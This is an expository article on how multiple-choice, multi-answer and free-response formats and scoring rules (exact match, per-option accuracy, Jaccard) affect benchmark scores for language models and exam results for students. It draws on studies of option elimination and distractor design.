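In a real test the model also sees the question, so the important measure is how much the options add. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In one condition, the model saw the question and the options before it started reasoning. In another, it saw only the question and wrote an answer, which a program compared with the answer key.

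Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options first. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% without options and could gain at most 22.66 points.

Some of any such gain is lucky guessing. Raman and colleagues therefore define exploitation as the gain beyond that,

$$E = \left(A_{\text{options}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{free}} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k},$$

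where $A_{\text{options}}$ and $A_{\text{free}}$ are the two accuracies and $k$ is the number of options. This is the score with options minus the score expected if the model guessed blindly whenever it couldn't solve the question. For o3 and four options, blind guessing would raise 77% to 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so if o3 did as well, its exploitation was between 7 and 17 points.

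Models sometimes answer a question correctly when given options but incorrectly without them. The simplest explanation, that the model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the closest option, accounted for only about 23% of these cases among reasoning models, but over 80% in two small Gemma models.

Grading may explain part of the gap, since the program can reject a numerical answer for having more digits than the key. To allow for such problems, Raman and colleagues also had models reason first, then see the options and reply with a single letter. They counted a question as solved if the model got it right either in this form or as a free answer, then subtracted the score models could reach using only the options. All but one of the models in this comparison still did better when they could see the options while reasoning. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) applies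 a similar check to questions about videos, by matching each free answer to an option afterwards.

MMLU-Pro's harder wrong options only partly stopped models from answering using the options alone. After allowing for chance, most models did worse this way on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, which differs from what Chandak and colleagues found with their specially trained model. But reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

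The conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its mistake. On the entropy question, Google's Gemma 3 (27B) calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin, the change in the gas alone, and picked the closest option, 3.2. Its mistake was to leave out the gas's surroundings, but the option it picked suggests an arithmetic error. Gemma also ignored the bare 0, which had been enough for the small trained model to find the answer without the question.

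### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the options. In their method, answer matching, a model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase, or a number within 1% of the reference, and doesn't have to solve the question.

The researchers first tested answer matching on hard mathematics problems, where a program can reliably verify free answers. With 0 as chance agreement and 1 as perfect, answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the program at 0.97. The multiple-choice version of the same problems agreed at only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing it. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference.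 On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where two of the researchers graded answers by hand, the best models for answer matching agreed with a human about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

Without answer options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored about 60%. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while some open models, including WizardLM 2 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, fell. Some of these ranking changes were statistically significant.

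Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about one day's news to six models, with and without five options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% without them, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models, so the order had more room to change in their study.

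Evaluating the 17 models on free answers cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the grader, and less when the smaller Llama 4 Scout was. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and models write longer ones when they are given options. They typically solve the problem first, and if their result isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one.

The larger drawback of removing the options is that many questions become unusable, because they make no sense without their options ("Which of the following...") or have several acceptable answers. GPQA Diamond shrank from 198 questions to 126, and MMLU-Pro lost more than half of its questions in the first round of filtering alone. The subset for human grading also had far fewer questions on law, history and psychology. With 126 questions and scores near 60%, the standard error of the difference between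 two models is about 6 points, compared with 2.4 points for two models scoring 93% and 95% on the full test. Removing the options leaves more room for scores to rise, but the gaps between models have to become about two and a half times as wide before the shorter test separates them equally well.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

A model can pick the right option every time and still mark some of the others as correct when asked about them separately. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took general and medical questions that a model answered correctly whatever order the options were in, then asked the same model a yes-or-no question about each option.

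GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options from the general questions but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B rejected 42% of the wrong ones. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would judge all four options correctly on about 37% of these questions, even though it had answered all of them perfectly in the original format.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that models choose whichever option seems least wrong. Some of the effect may instead come from a tendency to answer yes. That tendency would raise acceptance of every option equally, so it would cancel out when a model compares them.

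Models also often answered wrongly when the right option was missing. After Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose the replacement for 60% of the general questions, or 69% after seeing examples. These models are old, but Raman and colleagues found a similar problem in a reasoning model. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 correctly rejected all the other options in only 58% of cases.

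### One subject in seven formats

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history questions from school exercises and exams. The questions come in seven formats, including single-answer, several correct options, true or false, filling in missing words and finding wrong words in a text. The five best models on the single-answer questions scored between 94.3% and 96.5% on them. Averaged over all seven formats, the same five scored between 64.8% and 82.8%.

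Some of that spread may have little to do with art history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on single-answer questions and 6.2% on finding wrong words. On one of the fill-in formats, asking for a short justification changed individual models' scores by −35 to +41 points. Changes that large seem to reflect trouble with the answer format more than gaps in knowledge.

The 117 questions with several correct options separated models no better than the single-answer questions did. Their average discrimination was 0.47, compared with 0.61. This is weak evidence against the claim that the multi-answer format separates models better. Discrimination is defined using the total test score, which favours the single-answer questions because they make up 42% of the test. Spinaci and colleagues also note that the single-answer questions mainly separate weak models from capable ones. The questions with several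 correct options gave partial credit and covered different material, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

### Elimination as a skill

Ruling out wrong answers takes knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 written explanations from models that had seen only the answer options for ARC questions. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they got the answer right, but only 9% of the time if they got it wrong. The explanations passed several consistency checks, but they may not reflect how the models chose.

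In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. High accuracy from the options alone therefore doesn't prove that a test is broken. Balepur and colleagues suggest pairing questions that have the same options but different answers, since a model that ignores the question can get at most one of each pair right.

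Elimination inflates a model's score if the model will have to produce answers itself, because real problems seldom come with a list guaranteed to contain the solution. It is not a flaw when the test is for a model that will compare proposed answers, since that work involves ruling some out.

Free-form answers have problems too. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the grader would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that gives several answers at once. Their method also fails when a question has several different right answers, unless the reference lists them all.

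### What a second correct option would change

If several options may be correct and the respondent doesn't know how many, the last survivor is no longer the answer by default, and finding the best option isn't enough. Suppose that a model always recognises the correct option and rejects each of three wrong ones independently with probability $r$. With the promise of one right answer, it guesses among the options it hasn't rejected, and its expected score is

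$$\frac{1-r^4}{4(1-r)}.$$

If the model isn't told that exactly one option is correct, it has to reject all three wrong options itself. If it rejects each one independently with probability $r$, it rejects all three with probability $r^3$. For $r = 0.8$, its score falls from 74% to 51%.

Removing the promise of one correct option also helps to separate strong models. Two models with $r = 0.95$ and $r = 0.97$ would score 92.7% and 95.6% with the promise, and 85.7% and 91.3% without it. The gap nearly doubles, while its standard error grows by about a third. Real errors aren't independent and real models sometimes reject correct options, so the actual gain could be smaller, or absent.

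Only one option is correct throughout this calculation, so the improvement comes from no longer promising test-takers that there is exactly one. A second correct option is needed only to stop them from assuming it anyway. Telling them "two of these are correct" would make much of the elimination possible again. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) weakens elimination differently, by pooling the options of several questions into one list.

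A second correct option also makes picking the odd one out less reliable, although two options that resemble each other could become a new cue. Telltale wording still works as a cue, because if true statements tend to be longer or to open with "No", a model can apply that rule to each option. It can also still work backwards from the options, but it has to try all of them instead of stopping at the first that fits.

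The main limitation of questions with several correct options is that the model still recognises answers instead of producing them. Chandak and colleagues argue that such questions amount to checking each option separately, and they tested that task on their mathematics problems. The average score was about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers, but question-by-question agreement with the verified free answers was only 0.43, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.97 for answer matching. Checking options one at a time also prevents the model from comparing them directly, as *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) points out. A select-all-that-apply question would allow that comparison but keep some of the cues that come from it.

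## Questions with several correct options

Question formats that allow more than one correct answer differ in how many of the options a respondent has to judge. Teachers and exam boards tried these formats long before language models existed, so most of the evidence here comes from students.

### Four formats

Of the five earlier statements about water, only A, C and E are true. A test writer can use the list in any of these ways.

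| Format | What the respondent does | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Chooses one statement | 5 |
| Select all that apply (or multiple-response) | Marks every true statement, without knowing how many there are | 31, if at least one is true |
| Multiple true-false | Marks each statement true or false | 32 |
| Pick-N | Marks exactly three statements, as instructed | 10 |
| Combined-option | Chooses one of four ready-made combinations, such as "A, C and E" | 4 |

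Select-all-that-apply and multiple true-false questions require the same five judgements, but a blank on a select-all question is ambiguous because the respondent may have rejected the statement or never considered it. People also answer the two formats differently. *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format* (Couch, Hubbard and Brassil, 2018) cites research from 1941 in which students marked "true" more often than "false", especially when they had to judge every statement. It also cites a 1997 study in which students told to mark only the true options tended to leave options blank.

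Pick-N is the format closest to ordinary multiple choice, because a respondent who can rank the statements from most to least plausible only has to pick the top N.

### Solving a combined-option question from two facts

Exam researchers call combined-option questions complex multiple choice, or type K. The respondent still picks one option and knows that only one is right, so elimination works as before. Suppose that the water question offers these four combinations:

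1. A, B and C
2. B, C and E
3. A, C and E
4. A, D and E

A respondent who knows that sound travels faster in water than in air can reject statement B, and with it options 1 and 2. The remaining two options differ only in whether they include C or D. Anyone who also knows that water expands when it freezes (statement C) will therefore choose option 3 and get full credit without having to judge the other three statements, including the tricky D.

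Test-takers can also find the correct option here by counting letters. A, C and E each appear in three options, B in two and D in one, and the correct option is the one made up of the most common letters. *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats* (2003), a guide from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), warns question writers about this pattern, which arises because they start with the correct answer and vary it to make the wrong ones.

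Adding a single option such as "Both X and Y are correct", as MMLU-Pro+ does, creates a similar shortcut. A model that identifies X and Y as true can answer without evaluating the other options.

*Effect of Multiple Choice Question Format on Student Performance* (Malik, 2020) compared two formats for six questions in a standard physics test that ask which forces act on an object. In 2018, 207 students chose from a short list of combinations of forces. In 2019, 542 students instead answered yes or no for each force, and got credit only if every answer was right. Men's average fell from 56.5% to 44.6% and women's from 42.2% to 32.2%, although the two years' students did about equally well on the 24 unchanged questions. On a question about a boy moving in a circle on a rope, almost a third of the 2019 students gave a combination they couldn't have chosen from the original five options.

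Malik concludes that the combined-option format overestimates what students know. But some of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time with five combinations and about 6% with four yes-or-no answers. If those figures held for all six questions, blind guessing would explain all of the women's drop and almost two-thirds of the men's.

### Harder for students, but no better at separating them

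Question-writing experts have long advised against the combined-option format, and avoiding it is one of the rules Haladyna and Downing (1989) drew up from 46 textbooks. Haladyna (1990), in *Advances in Item Design*, adds that such questions are usually harder than ordinary ones but discriminate less well.

*Exploring how complex multiple-choice questions could contribute to inequity in introductory physics* (Young, Mills and colleagues, 2025) analysed 72,611 first attempts by 1,685 University of Michigan students at 951 old exam questions, 44 of them combined-option. Students answered 44.1% of the combined-option questions correctly and 51.9% of the others. All the combined-option questions tested concepts, while most of the others probably required calculation. The combined-option questions were still 4.8 points harder than a sample of ordinary conceptual questions.

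Combined-option questions were no better than ordinary ones at picking out the top students. Students who answered a combined-option question correctly had a 61.8% chance of getting an A in the course, compared with 60.2% for an ordinary question, a difference well within the error. Accuracy on ordinary questions tended to rise with students' scores on the ACT, a US college entrance exam, while accuracy on combined-option questions hardly changed. This difference, which would suggest that combined-option questions separate stronger from weaker students less well, wasn't statistically significant in the regressions.

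Young and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the format was fair. Women did about 12 points worse on combined-option questions than on ordinary ones, and men about 6 points worse. After allowing for students' other grades and ACT scores, the difference between women's and men's drops was just short of significance (p = 0.051). If the difference is real, the format is measuring something besides physics that lowers women's scores more than men's.

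In the same study, students who got less than an A lost 8.9 points on this format, and those who got an A lost 6.4. This is an indirect check on elimination, because if the ready-made combinations had mostly helped weaker students, those students should have lost less. However, these were practice questions that didn't count towards a grade, and the two sets weren't matched for content.

### Choosing the wrong options

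Adding correct options achieves little if the wrong ones are easy to spot, because a model could mark every option that sounds sensible and be right. Test writers therefore mix the correct options with distractors that are wrong in different ways.

Some distractors are close to the truth. Statement D gives 0 °C as the temperature at which fresh water is densest, but the correct value is about 4 °C. An answer of 60 °C would be just as false, but a respondent could reject it with a much vaguer idea of how water behaves.

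Some wrong options are half true. If A is true and B and D are false, the combined option "A and B" attracts respondents who recognise A and don't check B, whereas "B and D" attracts only those who believe at least one of the two false statements. A single statement can also be half true, but *Supporting comprehension* (Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) points out that the false part may be a trivial detail. The question then rewards careful reading more than understanding.

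The number of correct options should also vary between questions. If every question had three, respondents would soon notice, and a select-all-that-apply test would become a pick-three test. Couch and colleagues used a roughly even mix of questions with one, two and three true statements out of four. They left out questions with none or all four true because students in earlier interviews had been reluctant to choose those answers. Leaving them out makes elimination slightly easier, since a respondent who has rejected three statements can accept the fourth without knowing anything about it.

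There is some evidence that distractor quality affects discrimination, meaning how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, analysed 1,925 exam questions for veterinary students. Questions with implausible distractors were less likely to be both hard and discriminating, while questions whose options were separate true-or-false statements were more likely to be both. Those true-or-false questions still had only one correct answer, so the benefit may come from judging unrelated statements, whether or not several of them are true.

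### Why finding one answer is no longer enough

In the select-all-that-apply version of the water question, a model that has identified C as correct still has to evaluate every other statement separately. This is the main argument for questions with several correct options.

The argument describes how a careful respondent should answer, but the format doesn't require it. A model can still compare the options and mark the two or three that stand out. A multiple true-false question at least requires an explicit answer for each statement, though a model can give one without much thought.

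It must also be possible for several options to be true at once. Couch and colleagues give the example of a genetics problem asking what proportion of offspring will have a certain genotype. Only one number can be right, so accepting one option means rejecting the others. Many calculation questions have this form. Couch and colleagues also prefer ordinary multiple choice when the task is to compare options, such as choosing the best of several workable treatments.

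Judging statements separately doesn't always lead to deeper thinking, either. In three of four experiments by Hildenbrand and Wiley, students understood a text better after practising on multiple-choice questions than after practising on true-false ones. The researchers suggest that knowing one option is right gives students something to reason from. Their experiments measured learning, so they don't show which format is the better test.

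### The same statements in two formats

Couch and colleagues tested whether students who choose the right option have also judged the others correctly. They wrote 36 biology questions, each with one true statement and three false ones, and put them in the exams of an introductory university course. Half of the class saw each question as multiple choice, and the other half saw it with the same wording as multiple true-false. The analysis covers 194 students, and the two halves did equally well on the questions they shared.

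Students chose the right option 67% of the time, but only 36% of the answers in the true-false format were right on all four statements. On a question about how enzymes speed up reactions, the figures were 95% and 49%.

| Statement | Chose it (multiple choice) | Marked it true (true-false) |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 67% | 81% |
| Most popular distractor | 20% | 39% |
| Second distractor | 9% | 31% |
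| Third distractor | 4% | 23% |

The third distractor looks almost useless in the multiple-choice results, but nearly a quarter of students marked it true when they judged each statement separately. More students also marked the true statement correctly than had chosen it in the multiple-choice format.

Couch and colleagues estimate from the 67% and 36% that nearly half of the students who chose the right option would also have accepted a wrong one. This is an inference from two similar groups, because no student answered the same question both ways. It also assumes that the extra errors reflect what students believe, though some could come from carelessness or a habit of marking things true. The researchers found a similar pattern the next year with 16 new questions in a format close to select-all-that-apply, where students typed the letters of all the statements they thought were true.

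### Ranking options and accepting them

In *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, Brassil and Couch (2019) reanalyzed the same exam answers to see whether guessing or a habit of answering "true" could explain the results. In their statistical model, some students know whether each of the four statements is true. Others know the right answer but also believe the most popular distractor. The rest accept statement $j$ with probability $p_j$, which depends on how convincing they find it.

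In the true-false format, these unsure students judge each statement separately, apart from a slight preference for marking two as true. In the multiple-choice format they have to weigh the statements against each other. Their chance of choosing option $j$ works out as

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{o_j}{\sum_k o_k}, \qquad o_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

where $o_j$ is the odds of accepting statement $j$ on its own.

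For example, a student might accept the true statement with probability 0.7 and the three false ones with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. This student chooses the right option 63% of the time. The chance of judging all four statements correctly is $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8$, or about 24%.

This model fitted the exam answers better than one in which unsure students guessed at random. The share of students who marked all four true-false statements correctly was close to the estimated share who knew all four, while multiple-choice scores were well above that estimate, by an amount that varied from question to question. But Brassil and Couch estimated that knowledge from the same answers, with no outside test of it, so the close match partly results from their method. They expect the model to hold for questions with several true statements, but every question they analysed had only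 one.

The formula also shows a difficulty with multi-answer questions, which is that the score depends partly on how readily a student calls statements true. Suppose a second student ranks the statements in the same way, but all four odds are three times as high. The chance of choosing the right option is still 63%, because the factor of three cancels out, but the chance of judging all four statements correctly drops from 24% to 7%.

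Being lenient can also raise a score. If three of the four statements are true, and the first student accepts each true one with probability 0.7 and the false one with probability 0.2, their chance of a fully correct answer is 27%. Tripling the odds of accepting each statement raises that chance to 38%. Two students with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores, and which one scores higher depends on how many options are true.

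### What counts as correct?

NBME points out that medical examinees who have to mark every true option must decide how true an option has to be to count, and that this judgement may have nothing to do with medical knowledge. One of its examples is the statement that the incidence of cystic fibrosis is 1 in 2,000. Experts would want to know which country and ethnic groups it refers to. Adding "approximately" doesn't help, because nobody knows how wide a range it allows.

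Single-answer questions can work despite this kind of vagueness. In another NBME example, a patient has progressive weakness, and all five diagnoses are possible to some degree, but experts agree on which is most likely. If the question asked test-takers to select all that apply, it would have no clear answer.

By 2003, NBME no longer used any format that asks respondents to mark every true option. Its reviewers had to rewrite or discard such questions far more often than others. Writers who tried to make these questions unambiguous also ended up testing isolated facts instead of clinical judgement. When a question needs more than one answer, NBME prefers pick-N, in which respondents are told how many options to choose and so only have to rank them. Haladyna, by contrast, recommends multiple true-false questions because they are efficient.

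Respondents who aren't told the number of correct options may also try to guess it. They might stop at two because most questions seem to have two, or add a doubtful second option because one looks too few. A tendency to select too few or too many options is called count bias, and it can lower a score even when the respondent ranks every correct option above every incorrect one.

Respondents also have to follow the instruction to select every correct option. Most multiple-choice questions have one answer, so they may give a single letter out of habit. In a small study of 76 online marketing students, Oc and Hassen (2024), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Multiple-Answer and Single-Answer Multiple-Choice Questions*, explained the rules beforehand with a worked example. Students still scored lower when several options were correct, by 10 or 13 points in the first test and 4 or 9 in the second,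 depending on which of the paper's two tables is used. Any wrong selection cancelled all credit for the question, and the options differed between versions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format itself. One student complained of losing marks despite knowing almost 90% of the right answers.

### From students to language models

The formats work the same way for any respondent. A model can also solve the combined-option water question from two facts, and a lenient model gains or loses marks as a lenient student does. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers about separate options showed that the gap between choosing an answer and judging every option correctly also appears in models. This evidence is more direct than the student experiment's because the same model answered in both formats.

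We can't infer the size of the effect in models from its size in students. Some of the students' difficulty comes from reading load, unfamiliar instructions and anxiety about time, which models either don't have or have in a different form. Hildenbrand and Wiley cite a theory that people accept a statement automatically and need extra effort to reject it. If a model tends to answer "true", its training is a more likely cause.

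Models, like students, differ in how familiar they are with a question format. Young and colleagues recommend giving students plenty of practice with unusual question types so that nobody loses marks through inexperience. A developer who trains a model on select-all-that-apply questions could raise its score without teaching it any more about the subject.

Brassil and Couch note that multiple true-false tests are generally more reliable than multiple-choice tests, even after allowing for test length. This may well hold for model benchmarks too, since each question yields several judgements. But exams usually have to rank a whole class, while the open question for benchmarks is whether the format separates the very best models. The biology experiment suggests it may not, since the strongest students scored about the same in both formats and the weakest scored higher on true-false. Students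 received credit for each statement they judged correctly, though, and a stricter scoring rule might have produced a different pattern.

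## Scoring: all-or-nothing against partial credit

A response to a select-all-that-apply question can be partly right, so a scoring rule has to set how much credit it gets. *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items*, a conference abstract on physics tests, notes that there is still no standard practice. The rule affects both the average score and the gaps between models' scores, so a strict rule can make a benchmark look better at separating models than it is.

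### Six rules applied to one question

All the common scoring rules use four counts: the number of correct options on the list ($c$), the number of incorrect options ($i$), and the number of correct ($x$) and incorrect ($y$) options the respondent selected. Csaba's *Axiomatic Approach to Multiple-Choice Question Scoring* starts from these counts.

Exact match gives credit only if the selection is the same as the answer key. Per-option accuracy is the share of options that the respondent handled correctly, including incorrect options left unselected. Precision is the share of selected options that are correct, and recall is the share of correct options that the respondent selected. The Jaccard index divides the number of correct selections by the number of options in the selection, the key or both. Negative marking deducts points for wrong answers. The version in the table, plus/minus scoring,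 adds a point for each correct selection and subtracts one for each incorrect selection, with a minimum score of zero.

Suppose that a question has five options, of which A, C and D are correct.

| Rule | Score | A, C | A, C, D, E | All five | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if $x=c$ and $y=0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-option accuracy | $(x+i-y)/(c+i)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
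| Precision | $x/(x+y)$ | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Recall | $x/c$ | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | $x/(c+y)$ | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Plus/minus | $\max(0,\,x-y)/c$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The first two responses each contain one mistake. The respondent who chose A and C missed a correct option, while the one who chose A, C, D and E added a wrong one. Exact match, per-option accuracy and plus/minus scoring each give these two responses the same score, but precision and recall together distinguish them. Precision is undefined for an empty response because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, so the tester has to choose a value, usually 0.

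To score language models, Xu and colleagues calculate exact match, precision, recall and the Jaccard index for each question, then average each metric across questions. The Jaccard index gives no credit for rejecting a wrong option, so their description of it as treating each decision about an option independently isn't quite right. Adding five absurd options to the question above raises the per-option accuracy of the response "A, C" from 0.80 to 0.90, because the respondent has also rejected the absurd options. Its Jaccard index stays at 0.67. A test writer can therefore use easy distractors to inflate per-option accuracy, but not the Jaccard index.

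The Jaccard index also suits tests that mix formats. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) uses it for check-all-that-apply fields and notes that it gives the same result as exact match on single-choice fields.

### What a respondent who knows nothing can score

There are 31 ways to select at least one of five options, so a random selection has a 1 in 31 chance of an exact match. Random selections score much higher on average under the other rules. The table gives these averages for the same question, along with the highest average score a respondent can get without knowing anything about the subject.

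| Rule | Average for a random selection | Best blind strategy | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3.2% | Select the usual number of options | 10%, if that number is always three |
| Per-option accuracy | 50.3% | Select everything | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | None is better than any other | 60% |
| Recall | 51.6% | Select everything | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 40% | Select everything | 60% |
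| Plus/minus | 24.7% | Select everything | 33% |

For per-option accuracy, the best blind strategy depends on the share of correct options. If two of ten options are correct, a blank response scores 80%. For the Jaccard index, selecting everything is the best blind strategy even when most options are wrong. If two of five options are correct, selecting all five scores 40%, while choosing two at random scores 30% on average.

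Blind guessing can't raise precision, but selecting fewer options can. If precision is the only score, a respondent who is sure of one option should select it and ignore the rest. Recall has the opposite weakness, because selecting every option earns full recall, so neither measure works on its own.

The floor at zero weakens plus/minus scoring's penalty for guessing. When two of five options are correct, selecting just one at random would lose a tenth of the available marks on average if scores could go negative. With the floor, a wrong guess loses no marks, so the same selection gains a fifth on average.

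Exact match has by far the lowest chance floor, about one in a thousand with ten options. But guessing mostly obscures differences among weak models, so the low floor does little to separate the best ones.

### Why exact match spreads scores out

If a model judges each of $k$ options correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets the whole question right is

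$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^k.$$

If one model classifies 98% of options correctly and another classifies 99%, their exact-match scores on ten-option questions are $0.98^{10} = 81.7\%$ and $0.99^{10} = 90.4\%$, so a one-point gap in per-option accuracy becomes an 8.7-point gap in exact-match score.

The slope of $p^k$ shows how much the rule stretches a small difference:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,p^k = k\,p^{k-1}.$$

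Near $p = 1$ the slope is close to $k$, so with ten options exact match magnifies a difference in per-option accuracy almost tenfold. The slope falls below 1 when per-option accuracy drops below about 77%, and exact match then shrinks differences instead. For example, models that judge 70% and 72% of options correctly score 2.8% and 3.7%.

Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing scoring spreads out the scores of models that were crowded together near 100%. This doesn't remedy saturation, because rescaling the scores doesn't measure the differences between models any more precisely.

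### Does the wider gap separate models better?

To separate two models reliably, a test needs a gap that is large relative to its standard error. Suppose that the two models answer 500 questions with ten options each. Under exact match, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.817 \times 0.183 + 0.904 \times 0.096}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points},$$

so the gap of 8.7 points is about 4.0 standard errors. Under per-option accuracy, the same responses contain 5,000 separate judgements, and the standard error is

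$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.01}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.24 \text{ points}.$$

The one-point gap is then about 4.1 standard errors. Exact-match scoring makes both the gap and its standard error about nine times as large, so the models are no easier to tell apart.

The improvement comes from asking for more judgements. If the test had 500 questions with a single true-or-false statement each, the same two models would be only 1.3 standard errors apart. Ten judgements per question multiply that gap by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, however the tester combines them. A benchmark of 5,000 separate true-or-false questions could give the same result, but the model would have to read ten times as many questions.

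As long as mistakes are independent, exact match can never do better than per-option accuracy. In terms of the information measure used earlier for single items, the share of the information that exact match keeps is

$$\frac{k\,p^{k-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}.$$

Each of the $k$ terms in the denominator is at least $p^{k-1}$, so the share can't exceed 1. With ten options, the share is 30% for a model that judges 80% of options correctly, 59% at 90%, and 93% at 98.5%. A weak model makes several mistakes on most questions, and exact match gives two mistakes the same score as six. A very strong model rarely makes more than one mistake per question, so exact match loses little information.

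Exact match makes weaker models substantially harder to tell apart. On this test, the scores of two models that judge 80% and 82% of options correctly are 2.5 standard errors apart under per-option accuracy, but only 1.5 under exact match.

### When mistakes come in clusters

A model's mistakes on the options of one question are unlikely to be independent. A single misreading of the question may lead it to get every option wrong, and a single formula may be enough to settle several options. In that case, ten judgements about one question provide less evidence than ten judgements about separate questions.

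Suppose that on some share of the questions a model's ten judgements are either all right or all wrong, and that on the rest they are independent. The two models still judge 98% and 99% of options correctly overall.

| Questions on which all judgements stand or fall together | Exact-match gap (points) | Gap in standard errors, exact match | Gap in standard errors, per-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
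| None | 8.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Clustered mistakes weaken both rules, and when clustering is complete, ten options provide no more information than one. Partial clustering weakens exact match less, because a single misreading counts as one failed question under exact match but as ten failed judgements under per-option accuracy, which makes that score noisier. The size of this advantage depends on how the mistakes cluster. If they cluster because some questions are harder than others, the figures are 3.0 for exact match and 2.5 for per-option accuracy (assuming that the chance of a correct judgement follows a beta distribution and that the correlation between judgements is the same as in the 20% row).

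The same reasoning applies to faults unrelated to knowledge. Suppose the better model gives an unreadable reply to 1% of the questions and scores zero on those. Its per-option accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, level with the weaker model, but its exact-match score falls only from 90.4% to 89.5%, still almost eight points ahead. The wider gap between exact-match scores therefore has some practical value if the tester is worried about errors that affect whole replies rather than single options.

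An exact-match score also depends on whether a model's mistakes cluster in the same questions. A model that gets 2% of its judgements wrong at random scores 81.7% on ten-option questions. A model with just as many mistakes, all in 2% of the questions, scores 98%. This difference matters to a user who needs complete answers, but the two models are equally accurate for a user who needs reliable individual judgements.

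Exams show some evidence of clustering. In the biology experiment described earlier, the shares of students who judged each of the four statements correctly multiply to about 26%, but 36% got all four right. Part of that difference comes from some students knowing more than others and some questions being easier, so it doesn't measure clustering within a question alone. I expect the same to hold for models.

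### The same exam answers under dozens of rules

Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) measured how much the scoring rule matters in practice, using old dental exams from the University of Göttingen. Their paper, *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, collected 41 scoring rules from the literature and applied 40 of them to 1,931 responses to 48 pick-N questions and 828 responses to 18 multiple true-false questions. It left out one rule that works only with four options.

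| Rule | Pick-N average | Multiple true-false average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of all the rules | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Per-option accuracy | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Half a point for a single mistake | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Exact match | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Lowest of all the rules | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The students' answers are the same in every row, but the average score on the true-false questions ranges from almost zero to almost full marks. With a pass mark of 60%, the scoring rule could determine whether a student passes.

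The score in the lowest row is only a rescaled exact-match score. The rule gives a point for a fully correct response and takes one away for anything else, so its average is twice the exact-match average minus one. It would rank the students in exactly the same order as exact match. Comparing averages can't show whether two rules rank students the same way, or which rule separates them best.

The rows in between show more of what exact match discards. The half-point rule gives 1 for a perfect response, 0.5 for one with a single mistake and 0 for the rest. Its true-false average, compared with that of exact match, implies that about 51% of responses were perfect, 33% had one mistake and 16% had more. Exact match gives zero to both of the last two groups, although responses with one mistake were about twice as common as those with more. Students hardly ever make exactly one mistake in pick-N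 questions, because selecting a wrong option in place of a right one counts as two.

These averages also allow a rough check of the $p^k$ formula. The true-false questions had five or six statements, so a per-option accuracy of 86.1% would give an exact-match score of 41% to 47% if mistakes were independent. The actual score was 51%, which again suggests that mistakes cluster somewhat, though the same caution about differences between students and questions applies.

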